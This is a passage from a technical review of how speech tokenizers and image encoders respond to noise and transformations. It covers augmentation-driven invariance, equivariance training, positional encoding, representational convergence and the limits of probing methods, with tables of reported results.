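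*StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even tokenizers trained to transcribe speech change many tokens under mild noise. Their training penalises only errors in the final transcript, so the tokens can change as long as the transcript stays correct. The average edit distance under noise was 26.2 for one such tokenizer and 38.7 for another, CosyVoice2, compared with 20.2 for HuBERT with 500 clusters.

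The StableToken tokenizer starts from Whisper and passes each frame through five parallel branches. Each branch produces 13 bits, and a majority vote decides each bit separately. The vote can produce the right token even if every branch gets it wrong. In a smaller example with three branches and three bits, if the right token is 111 and the branches return 011, 101 and 110, each bit still has a majority of ones. During training, a minority of the branches receive a noisy version of the speech, and a penalty pulls all branches towards their average. The edit distance fell to 10.2.

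Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, instead remove the voice before clustering. They collect frames with matching sounds from 251 speakers and write the frames of speaker k as

Xₖ ≈ CSₖ

C describes the sounds and is the same for every speaker, while the matrix Sₖ adds the speaker's voice. Replacing one speaker's matrix with another's changes the voice linearly, so in this model a change of speaker is a case of linear equivariance. A second matrix, fitted by least squares, estimates C for new speakers. The finished tokenizer is called Facto.

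Facto's edit distance under noise was 27.3, less than half that of FocalCodec, another tokenizer built on WavLM. Removing the voice explains little of this difference, since it lowered the distance by only 1.1 to 2.8 points in tests that clustered WavLM frames with and without that step, using the same number of dimensions. Clustering without that step was already far more stable than FocalCodec, so most of the difference comes from how a tokenizer turns frames into tokens.

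The voice doesn't disappear completely from C either. Probes could still predict a speaker's average pitch with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.86 from the original frames, but R² for how much the pitch varied fell from 0.62 to 0.22. The character error rate of a small speech recogniser fell from 10.9% to 9.0%. Like the deeper layers of an image encoder, C can't have gained information about the words, so this improvement means the words are easier to read from it.

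In *Content is What Remains*, Wagner, Thallinger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned HuBERT on recordings of different people saying the same sentences, training it to give matching sequences for matching words. The resulting system, PINT, reduced the accuracy of a speaker probe from 93.1% to 1.2%. The normalised edit distance between different speakers' tokens for the same sentence fell from 0.228 to 0.066, and the word error rate of a recogniser trained on the frames improved from 11.0% to 9.8%. However, the accuracy of an emotion probe also fell, from 55% to 32%, and the embedding is useless for identifying speakers.

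Unlike the four-axis study, these projects include pairs of systems with similar accuracy and different responses. In the first two rows below, word error measures how accurately a recogniser transcribes speech rebuilt from the tokens, and edit distance measures the effect of noise. In the last two rows, the recogniser takes the tokens directly as input, and edit distance compares different speakers saying the same sentence. The edit distances use different test sets and definitions, so they are comparable only within a row.

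| Pair | Word error, % | Edit distance, % |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 / StableToken | 4.3 / 3.8 | 38.7 / 10.2 |
| FocalCodec / Facto | 3.0 / 3.1 | 58.9 / 27.3 |
| PINT with only a CTC loss / full PINT | 12.0 / 12.1 | 31.8 / 6.6 |
| PINT without noise training / full PINT | 12.5 / 12.1 | 14.1 / 6.6 |

FocalCodec and Facto both build on WavLM, and the versions compared here produce 25 tokens per second from a list of 8,192 possible tokens. The PINT versions are even more alike, because they share an architecture and a starting encoder. Recognisers made almost the same number of errors with tokens from the PINT version trained only with a CTC loss as with tokens from the full version, but a speaker probe was 43.0% accurate on the CTC-only version and 1.2% accurate on the full one.

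When Wagner and colleagues played recordings of pure noise, full PINT, which includes noise training, assigned a single token to all of it, while the version without noise training used 198 of its 200 tokens. The two versions' word error rates on clean speech differed by less than half a percentage point.

How stable a tokenizer appears also depends on what it is compared with. CosyVoice2 was the least stable of the transcription-trained tokenizers that Song and colleagues tested. But *Character-Level Prosody Control for Mandarin Speech Synthesis* (2026) found that its tokens changed less than those of three tokenizers designed to reconstruct sound when volume, pitch or noise was slightly altered. One of the three, TaDiCodec, replaced nearly all its tokens under the stronger changes. The paper treats this only as a hint that transcription training suppresses detail such as pitch, because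 it tested just one transcription-trained tokenizer.

A speech tokenizer that withstands random noise may not withstand changes designed to cause errors. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) reports that StableToken's score on a speech-understanding task fell from 96.7 to 95.4 under random noise, but to 35.0 under a deliberate attack.

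## Where the differences come from: objectives, augmentation, architecture and scale

The speech tokenizers with matching word error rates differed in stability because their developers trained them differently. Released image encoders usually differ in several respects at once, including training objective, data and size. The best evidence about causes comes from the few experiments that change only one of these.

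### Why a contrastive loss removes what the augmentation changes

In SimCLR and similar methods, the loss for one altered copy of an image is

ℓ = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ))]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between the network's outputs for this copy and the other copy of the same image. Each s₋ is the similarity to a copy of a different image. The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Devillers and Lefort set it to 0.2 on ImageNet.

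Toy encoders A and B show the effect. A outputs only the class, as (y, 0), and B adds the brightness, as (y, 2b). Suppose the augmentation changes brightness, so that one copy of a dog is bright (b = 0.5) and the other dark (b = −0.5). The only other picture in the batch is a bright cat. B's outputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the dog and (−1, 1) for the cat. Its output for the bright dog has a similarity of 0 to its outputs for both the dark dog and the cat, so the loss is 0.69. A gives both copies of the dog the same output and the cat the opposite one, so its loss is 0.00005.

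If the augmentation doesn't change brightness, B does better. In a batch with two copies each of a bright dog and a dark dog, the encoder must match each copy with its pair and distinguish it from the two copies of the other dog. A gives all four copies the same output and has a loss of 1.10, while B matches bright with bright and has a loss of 0.013. Contrastive training therefore favours encoders that keep what the two copies of an image share and other images lack, and that drop what the augmentation varies.

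Colour changes became a standard augmentation because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour without recognising any object. Devillers and Lefort point out that researchers chose the usual set of augmentations by trying combinations and keeping the one with the best ImageNet accuracy. Labels therefore influence contrastive encoders indirectly, by favouring augmentations that suit object recognition.

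Masked prediction has no comparable penalty for keeping brightness. An autoencoder that reconstructs raw pixels minimises

L = (1/m) Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

over the m hidden patches, where xᵢ is the true patch and x̂ᵢ the prediction. The hidden patches of a bright photograph are usually bright too, so an encoder that drops brightness makes the predictions worse. If the prediction could use no information about brightness, the best guess would be the average, and the squared error in the toy example would be at least the variance of b, which is 1/12.

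How well masked training preserves a factor depends on the prediction target. HuBERT predicts the cluster of each masked audio frame, so its training does less to preserve details that don't affect the cluster. Masked training also doesn't require a factor to be easy to recover from the average of the patch embeddings, which many probes use as input.

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) tested which encoders keep simple visual properties. They ranked photographs by edge density, colour warmth and texture, and took the highest, middle and lowest 100 for each property, which gave nine categories. For each photograph, they then counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in embedding space shared a category with it. Random neighbours would match 15.2% of the time.

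In early layers, more than 48% of neighbours matched in every network. The share fell substantially in the late layers of two supervised classifiers (a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt), but stayed high in DINOv2 and in iGPT, which learns by predicting the next pixel. The drop in the supervised classifiers agrees with the weak colour readings that Plachouras and colleagues got from supervised encoders.

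DINOv2 retains some of the information that image alterations affect, even though it was trained on altered copies. Its training also includes a loss on masked patches, which may help preserve this detail. Model size could also contribute, because DINOv2 and iGPT each have over a billion parameters, while the two classifiers have about 300 to 350 million.

### The same encoder with different augmentations

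The strongest evidence that augmentation causes the differences comes from three ResNet-50 encoders that Ericsson and Gouk trained with MoCo-v2, changing only the augmentations. After a hue change, the embeddings' similarity to the original embeddings was 0.42 for the spatial encoder (trained with crops and flips) and 0.99 for the appearance encoder (trained with colour changes and blur). After rotation, it was 0.70 for the spatial encoder and 0.09 for the appearance encoder.

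Neither encoder had seen rotated pictures in training, so the invariance extended to related changes. The spatial encoder also had a similarity of 0.87 for upside-down pictures, compared with 0.59 for the appearance encoder. The appearance encoder was more stable to sharpening (0.91 against 0.50). Inverting the colours was an exception, with nearly equal similarities for the spatial encoder (0.59) and the appearance encoder (0.58).

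Ericsson and Gouk then compared photographs showing real changes to the scene or camera. The spatial encoder was more stable when the viewpoint on an object changed (0.88 against 0.64), and the appearance encoder was more stable under different exposures (0.96 against 0.69). The spatial encoder was also more stable when a spotlight moved around an object (0.90 against 0.79), although its training included no lighting changes. The researchers note that a moving spotlight hides different parts of the object, so its effect may be more like a crop than a colour change.

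They also trained linear probes on the frozen embeddings for six tasks. The first three in the table are recognition tasks, scored by accuracy. The other three, which involve locating facial landmarks or body joints, are scored by R².

| Task | Spatial | Appearance | Default | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Caltech101, objects | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
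| Flowers | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 300W, facial landmarks | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| CelebA, facial landmarks | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Leeds Sports Pose, body joints | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The spatial and appearance encoders have similar average scores, 0.54 and 0.53, but they differ widely on individual tasks. They score 0.74 and 0.20 on flowers, and 0.17 and 0.68 on the 300W landmarks. The similarity in the averages depends on having three tasks of each kind. On the three recognition tasks, the spatial encoder averages 0.77 and the appearance encoder 0.54. On the other three, they average 0.30 and 0.52. Averaging accuracy with R² is also questionable because the two scores have different scales.

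Because these two encoders don't tie on every task, they are a weaker example of equal accuracy with different responses than a pair that does. They still provide strong evidence that augmentation causes the differences, since they share an architecture, a dataset and a loss. Ericsson and Gouk report only one spatial and one appearance encoder, so we can't tell how much chance contributed, but it is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those for hue and rotation.

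The invariances were far from complete. In computer-drawn scenes, non-linear probes on the spatial encoder still predicted an object's three rotation angles with an R² of 0.62 to 0.67, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the appearance encoder. This is partly because the contrastive loss acts on the output of the small network added for training, so the encoder's embedding can retain information that this output lacks.

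### Training encoders to be equivariant

If augmentation removes useful information, one remedy is to train the encoder to keep track of each alteration. EquiMod, the method of Devillers and Lefort, leaves the usual contrastive loss in place and adds a second task:

1. Pass the original image and an altered copy through the encoder and a second small network.
2. Give a predictor the output for the original, along with the details of the alteration, such as the position of the crop and the size of the hue shift.
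3. Train the predictor, the encoder and the second small network together, so that the prediction matches the output for the altered copy and differs from the outputs for other images.

EquiMod changed linear-probe accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 71.57% to 72.30% with EquiMod. BYOL, which learns from pairs of altered copies without contrasting them with other images, fell from 74.03% to 73.22% when trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), although EquiMod had helped it in shorter runs. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR rose from 90.96% to 92.79% and BYOL from 90.44% to 91.57%.

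To check for collapse into invariance, Devillers and Lefort compared the predictor's output with an unchanged copy of the original output. On ImageNet, the predictor moved the output substantially towards the correct one for colour changes and moderately for crops and blur, but hardly at all for mirroring and conversion to grey. They measured this on the second small network's output, so the result doesn't establish that the encoder's own embedding is equivariant.

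*Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations* (Garrido, Najman and LeCun, 2023) found that EquiMod's predictor added no information about rotation in three dimensions. The paper's benchmark contains about 2.5 million computer-drawn images, showing 52,472 objects from 55 classes in 50 views each. The object's rotation and the colours of the floor and the light vary between views. EquiMod's original predictor is a single linear layer that receives the old output and the rotation side by side. Training can set the layer's weights on the rotation to zero so that it copies the old output, which is what happened in these experiments.

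The replacement predictor computes its weights from the rotation. A linear map takes the four numbers that describe the rotation and produces a matrix, which then multiplies the old output. Because the map has no constant term, the matrix would be all zeros if those numbers had no effect, so the predictor's output has to depend on them.

The split method divides the 512-number embedding into two halves. The loss makes the first half similar across views of an object, while the second half has to change with the object's rotation in a way the predictor can model. The method builds on VICReg, which pulls the embeddings of altered copies of an image together and keeps the outputs varied without contrasting different images. AugSelf, another method in the comparison, trains a network to predict the alteration between two views from their embeddings.

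| Training method | Object class, accuracy | Rotation, R² | Colour, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 84.74% | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| SimCLR | 86.73% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| SimCLR with AugSelf | 85.11% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| EquiMod, original predictor | 87.19% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| EquiMod, new predictor | 87.19% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Split method | 82.94% | 0.73 | 0.07 |

The two EquiMod rows are an unusually clean example of encoders that are equally accurate but respond differently to transformations. The encoders have the same architecture, training data and classification accuracy, and the two versions of EquiMod differ only in a predictor that is discarded after training. Yet a probe recovers the rotation between two views with an R² of 0.47 from one encoder and 0.60 from the other.

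Compared with VICReg, the split method raised the rotation score from 0.41 to 0.73 and lowered classification accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Rotation was much easier to predict from the second half (R² of 0.73) than from the first (0.23), but a probe could predict object class with over 80% accuracy from either half. Garrido and colleagues suggest that predicting the effect of a large rotation requires knowing what the object is.

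Garrido and colleagues also tested the predictors by searching for the correct view among the 50 views of an object. The split method's prediction was closest to the correct view 30% of the time. EquiMod's was closest 5% of the time even with the new predictor, near the 2% expected from guessing. The encoder can therefore contain information about a rotation without making the rotated view reliably predictable. The researchers warn that this search could understate EquiMod's success if rotation contributes little to the length of its outputs.

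A further comparison confirms the effect of augmentation. When both copies came from the same view and differed only by ordinary image alterations, SimCLR's colour score rose from 0.30 to 0.83, but its classification accuracy fell from 86.73% to 71.21%. To avoid choosing between such outcomes during training, *In-Context Symmetries* (2024) uses the same benchmark to train one model that becomes invariant to rotation and equivariant to colour, or the reverse, depending on the context it receives.

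*Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the two losses at different depths of a 12-layer vision transformer. The usual invariance loss acts on the final output, and the equivariance loss acts on the third layer, where the network still has one embedding for each patch of the picture. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees should rotate this grid of embeddings by 90 degrees, so the researchers can specify T' in advance instead of training a predictor. They leave cropping out of the part of each batch that trains equivariance because it has no inverse.

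Adding an equivariance loss and changing the batches raised the ImageNet accuracy of MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo-v2, from 68.44% to 69.28%. Changing the batches alone raised it to 68.82%, so the loss accounts for only 0.46 of the 0.84 points. With the encoder frozen, average precision in object detection, which depends on position, rose from 0.225 to 0.242.

Moving the loss to later layers made the final embeddings more equivariant but reduced accuracy:

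| Layer with the equivariance loss | ImageNet accuracy | Equivariance, rotation | Equivariance, mirroring | Equivariance, rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.44% | 0.804 | 0.870 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 69.28% | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.945 |
| 9 | 68.72% | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.957 |
| 12 | 68.18% | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.957 |

The first and last rows differ by about a quarter of a percentage point in accuracy, while the rotation score rises from 0.804 to 0.924. These scores are raw cosine similarities, so embeddings that all point in similar directions could inflate them. The trade-off at the last layer still fits the results for other methods. Lee and colleagues found that moving the additional loss from the last layer to the third raised EquiMod's accuracy from 68.95% to 69.51% and AugSelf's from 67.55% to 68.23%.

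### Positional encoding in vision transformers

A transformer's attention step treats patches as an unordered set, so the network needs another way to represent each patch's position. DINOv2 adds a learned vector for each position at the start of the network. DINOv3 uses rotary encoding, which rotates parts of each patch's vectors in every layer by an angle that depends on the patch's position.

In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about position reaches the final embeddings. They used 100 microscope images of materials with no preferred direction, where a patch's content gives little clue to its location. For each image, they trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates of some patches and tested it on the rest.

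| Encoder | Positional encoding | Position R² |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-B | Learned | 0.76 |
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-B | Learned | 0.79 |
| Supervised on ImageNet, ViT-B | Learned | 0.07 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | Learned | 0.12 |
| DINOv3, ViT-S+ | Rotary | 0.97 |
| EVA02, ViT-B | Rotary | 0.09 |

The type of encoding doesn't explain the pattern, since both types appear with high and low scores. The masked autoencoder and the supervised ViT-B have the same network size and type of encoding but score 0.79 and 0.07. The training objective is a more likely cause. A masked autoencoder has to predict what belongs at particular positions, while a classifier usually gives a dog the same label wherever it appears in the image. The segmentation model SAM, which scores 0.77, complicates this explanation because its masked pretraining was followed by supervised training on a task that also depends on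 position.

To isolate the effect of positional encoding, Pawlowsky and colleagues made two modified copies of a small DINOv2. They replaced the learned positions in one with ALiBi, which lowers the attention between two patches as the distance between them grows, and removed positional encoding from the other. They trained both copies to reproduce the original DINOv2's embeddings, except for the four numbers most strongly related to position.

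They tested all three encoders on segmentation, which assigns every part of a picture to a class. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes. They transformed each picture, ran it through the encoder, reversed the transformation on the grid of patch embeddings and passed the result to a probe. An encoder equivariant to the transformation would score the same as it does on the original pictures.

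| Encoder | Unchanged | Rolled | Upside down | Rotated 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.456 |
| ALiBi | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.499 | 0.445 |
| No positional encoding | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.482 | 0.436 |

Rolling shifts the picture sideways or vertically and wraps whatever leaves one edge around to the opposite edge. It hardly affected any of the encoders, but rotation lowered each one's score by about 40%. Positional encoding can't be the main reason, because the encoder without it lost just as much. Rotation also turns the content of every patch, so horizontal edges become vertical, and rotating the patch grid back afterwards doesn't undo this. Most training photographs are upright, so training does little to make an encoder treat both orientations alike.

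The three encoders segment photographs almost equally well but encode very different amounts of information about position. On the microscope images, the position R² was 0.86 for the original and −0.06 for the ALiBi version. A segmentation probe with plenty of labels can learn to ignore directions that encode only position, so the difference barely affects its score.

The difference matters when labels are scarce. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a classifier on five images of nickel alloys, starting with one scribbled label per class in each image. With these first labels, the overlap score on other images was 0.57 using ALiBi embeddings and 0.29 using the original embeddings. With more labels, the best scores were 0.75 and 0.69, respectively. A classifier can mistake position for material when the few labelled areas lie in different parts of the image.

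### Do larger encoders become alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even across different architectures, training objectives and types of data. If the convergence were complete, choosing between large encoders would matter much less.

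Their main test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, it found the ten images closest to the image in a vision encoder's embedding space, and the ten captions closest to the caption in a language model's. The score was the share of neighbours the two lists had in common. More capable language models agreed more with vision encoders, both on this measure and on measures of overall arrangement, such as CKA.

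*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can produce part of this trend. For unrelated embeddings, the CKA expected by chance grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, and some models in the comparison had eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The usual procedure also compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reports the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

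Their correction shuffles the pairing of images and captions 200 times in its standard set-up and repeats the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers. If s is the real score and t the threshold that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

(s − t) / (1 − t)

with negative values set to zero. Shared neighbours need little correction, because two unrelated models would agree on only 10 of 1,023 possible neighbours, about 1%, whatever their size.

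After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision encoders fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues found no remaining agreement on the distances between nearby inputs. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, a weaker claim that they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

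Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 images, and they found that the number of neighbours has to grow in proportion to the collection to keep the agreement from collapsing. In a collection of a million images, that would mean about 10,000 neighbours. Two models could both place a photograph among 10,000 pictures of animals but rank different ones as most similar. The rise in agreement with language ability also levels off for recent models.

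*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that CKA compares similarities across the whole collection, while the neighbour test is local and compares only which inputs are close. Because the measures differ in both respects, contrasting their results doesn't by itself show whether scale (global or local) or the use of distances is responsible for the difference. Agreement also varies between images. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models agree on each image, and finds that selecting images by this measure changes how well vision and language models match.

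*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes another test. It argues that if brains and capable models both approximate the same reality, models should become more similar to brain activity as they grow larger and more capable. Such a trend would support the hypothesis, but it would not show that models agree in detail.

Mahaut and Baroni found that vision encoders partially converge but still differ clearly. They took each image's nearest neighbour in one embedding space and checked how it ranked in another, scoring perfect agreement as 0 and no agreement as about 1. Layers at similar relative depths usually matched best. DINOv2's late layers predicted the supervised transformer's neighbours with a score of 0.4 or lower, while prediction in the other direction scored about 0.6. DINOv2 therefore retained distinctions that the supervised transformer had lost, although both are large, capable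 networks.

Even if two encoders converged completely on ordinary pictures, they could still respond differently to a transformation. For example, toy encoder B outputs (y, 2b), and a variant of it could cap the second number at 1. Ordinary brightness never exceeds 0.5, so the two give identical embeddings for every ordinary picture. Brightening a medium dog by 1.5 moves B's embedding to (1, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.32 to the original, and the variant's to (1, 1), which has a similarity of 0.71.

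A test of convergence could detect this only if it included transformed images, but the 1,024 pairs used by Gröger and colleagues are ordinary images with their captions. Where researchers have measured responses to transformations directly, the effect of model size has varied. Larger ResNets were less stable under JPEG compression, while larger DINO encoders were more stable.

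## How much a wider set of probes can reveal

Encoders with equal class accuracy can respond very differently to brightening, and we may miss the difference because we probe for too few properties. For example, suppose toy encoder A outputs only the class, while toy encoder B outputs both the class and the brightness. If we brighten half the pictures by 1.5 and train a probe to identify the brightened ones, it is right 50% of the time on A and 100% on B, so one extra probe separates two encoders that tied on classification.

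The same thing happens in trained networks. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) extended a classifier's representation with extra numbers trained to respond to transformations, while keeping the classifier's predictions fixed. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a probe that identifies the transformation rose from 59.48% to 79.07%. A random addition of the same length made no difference.

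### Probes that identify the transformation

*Substance or Style* (Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest early test of this kind. It altered every ImageNet photograph in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation, hue shifts, text overlays and style transfer, which repaints a photograph to resemble another picture. The unaltered originals made a 31st class. A probe with one hidden layer received the embedding of a single picture and had to identify which of the 31 classes it belonged to, so guessing would be right 3% of the time. The four-axis study's probe for parameters had an easier task because it also received the embedding of the original picture.

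A second task grouped the transformations into nine categories, plus one for unaltered pictures. The probe trained on 28 transformations, and the test added 15 new ones, including seven new styles. Two of the six encoders, ALIGN and CAN, are new here. ALIGN, like CLIP, learns from images and text, while CAN combines masking with a contrastive loss and noise prediction. The table gives accuracies in percent.

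| Encoder | ImageNet classes | 31 transformations | New kinds of noise | New styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 76.0 | 98.3 | 86.3 | 49.3 |
| Masked autoencoder | 70.1 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 28.9 |
| SimCLR | 74.5 | 93.1 | 59.6 | 54.3 |
| CLIP | 84.6 | 96.5 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| ALIGN | 84.2 | 96.7 | 85.7 | 69.6 |
| Supervised ViT | 77.8 | 94.1 | 61.1 | 41.9 |

All six encoders retain enough information to identify familiar transformations, but they differ much more on new ones. CLIP and ALIGN did better on new styles than the two encoders trained with masking, while the masked autoencoder did best on new noise. Captions often mention a picture's style, which may have helped CLIP and ALIGN. But SimCLR, which learned without captions, also beat both masked encoders on styles.

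CLIP and ALIGN differ by only 0.3 points on ImageNet classes and 0.2 points on the wider probe of 31 transformations, but by 17 points on new styles. The wider probe didn't reveal this last difference, and although researchers can always add another test, they can't cover every possible transformation.

The probe's mistakes on SimCLR are consistent with SimCLR's training on colour changes. After one large hue shift, the probe classed 45% of pictures as unaltered. Much of SimCLR's invariance lies in the small network added for training. A linear probe identified 88.2% of transformations from the encoder's embedding but only 72.2% from that network's output. A probe with a hidden layer of about 16,000 units identified 82.8% from the same output, so the output still contained some of the information that the linear probe missed.

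In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on 47 image encoders to detect differences in JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing that people can hardly see. Image-text encoders retained the most information, with some probes exceeding 80% accuracy on all three, and self-supervised encoders generally retained the least. They also tried to identify the camera's manufacturer, after hiding 95% of each photograph so that the probe couldn't rely on the subject. Every image-text encoder exceeded 20% accuracy, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

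These traces can come from coincidences in the training data. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, varied how often its pictures had that setting, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data. When settings and classes were unrelated, a probe could barely predict the setting. As the link grew stronger, the probe became more accurate, and so did probes for resizing and camera manufacturer, which the researchers hadn't linked to the classes. An encoder's sensitivity can therefore depend on accidental patterns in its data as well as on its loss and augmentations.

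### What a probe's success or failure establishes

If a probe can reliably identify a transformation, the embedding must contain information about it. *Probing the Equivariance of Image Embeddings*, an earlier version of the work by Rashtchian and colleagues, calls such embeddings equivariant. That is too strong, because equivariance also requires the embedding to change according to a rule when the input is transformed.

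A probe can detect a transformation perfectly whether or not the embedding follows a fixed rule. Toy encoder E outputs the class and the distance from medium brightness. That distance lies between 0 and 1 for ordinary pictures and between 2 and 4 after brightening by 1.5, so a probe detects the brightening every time, even though E's embedding follows no fixed rule. A probe also detects it every time with B and C, which both follow rules.

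Successful detection also doesn't show how far embeddings move, because stretching or shrinking B's second number changes the cosine similarity but leaves detection perfect. It doesn't show that factors have separate directions either. D adds brightness and class into a single number, yet the best possible probe still detects the brightening in 87.5% of cases.

Rashtchian and colleagues argue that if no probe, however complex, can detect a transformation, the encoder must be nearly invariant to it. This doesn't follow when the probe receives only one embedding. Brightening pictures by just 0.2 moves every embedding in B, but most brightened pictures look like ordinary bright ones. The best possible probe can therefore correctly tell brightened from unaltered pictures only 60% of the time. If it received the embeddings from both before and after brightening, it would always be right. The researchers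 reduced this problem by choosing transformations they expected trained people to recognise without error.

### Which measurements matter for which uses

Extra information about transformations need not harm classification with a trained probe. Rashtchian and colleagues trained one network to predict both the object and the transformation from the same hidden layer. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures differed by at most 0.4 percentage points from that of a network that predicted only the object. A trained classifier can learn to ignore movement in its null space, so the most relevant test is its accuracy on transformed inputs. With CLIP, accuracy still fell from 84.6% on unaltered pictures to 71.6% on transformed ones.

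Nearest-neighbour retrieval depends directly on distances between embeddings, with no trained classifier to filter out irrelevant movement. Ramos and colleagues found that 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space were taken with the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone), compared with 54.1% for DINOv2.

To measure the effect on object recognition, Stojnić and colleagues changed how the training pictures were processed for each test picture. Suppose the test picture is a heavily compressed picture of a dog. In the easy version, the training pictures of dogs are also heavily compressed and all the others are lightly compressed. In the hard version, the dtog pictures are lightly compressed and the others heavily compressed. The distraction score is the difference in nearest-neighbour accuracy between the two versions, and it is zero if compression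 has no effect.

They also trained image-text encoders on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures, in which camera settings had a strong, natural or weak link to the subject. They calculated a similar distraction score from retrieval on photographs from different types of camera. The strong link consistently produced more distraction, but the probes for camera information gave less conclusive results. A wider set of probes could therefore have missed a difference that affects retrieval.

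Speech encoders show a similar gap between distances and probes. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, tested how well nine encoders could tell whether two recordings came from the same speaker. They ran the test once with a trained network and once using only the similarity of the embeddings. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was −0.02. HuBERT Large came first by similarity and last with the trained network. The two tests also weighted the encoders' layers differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

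Distances can still help predict how trained classifiers will perform. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how six image encoders responded to nine kinds of common edit, such as compression and changes in brightness. Their robustness scores could predict the effect on downstream performance. Such a relationship holds on average, so there can still be exceptions like B, whose embedding moves a long way without affecting the class probe.

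Editing and generation demand the most from an embedding. To brighten a picture by changing its embedding, a program must know where the new embedding should be and leave other properties unchanged. In toy encoder C, adding a fixed amount to the second number brightens dogs but darkens cats, even though a non-linear probe reads brightness perfectly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes measuring a property with a linear probe from changing it by adding a vector. For editing and generation, representation equivariance and disentanglement matter more than a transformation probe's accuracy.

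### Control tasks and description length

A probe's score also depends on what the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, a language model that produces an embedding for each word in a sentence. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

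| Probe and layer | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is much better at memorising. The untrained layer's accuracy is within 0.3 points of that of ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity is almost 11 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained layer rely more on recognising individual words.

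Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes, but they have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, so the control task differs from the real one in more than randomness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe reached 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective, although the researchers' other tests had found it to be the most selective.

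The method also doesn't transfer directly to images. Words recur in the training and test data, but photographs usually don't, so no probe could predict random labels for new photographs. One alternative is to give each ImageNet class a random label, which would measure how easily a probe can memorise classes. Rashtchian and colleagues used neither control tasks nor random encoders, but they recommend both for future work.

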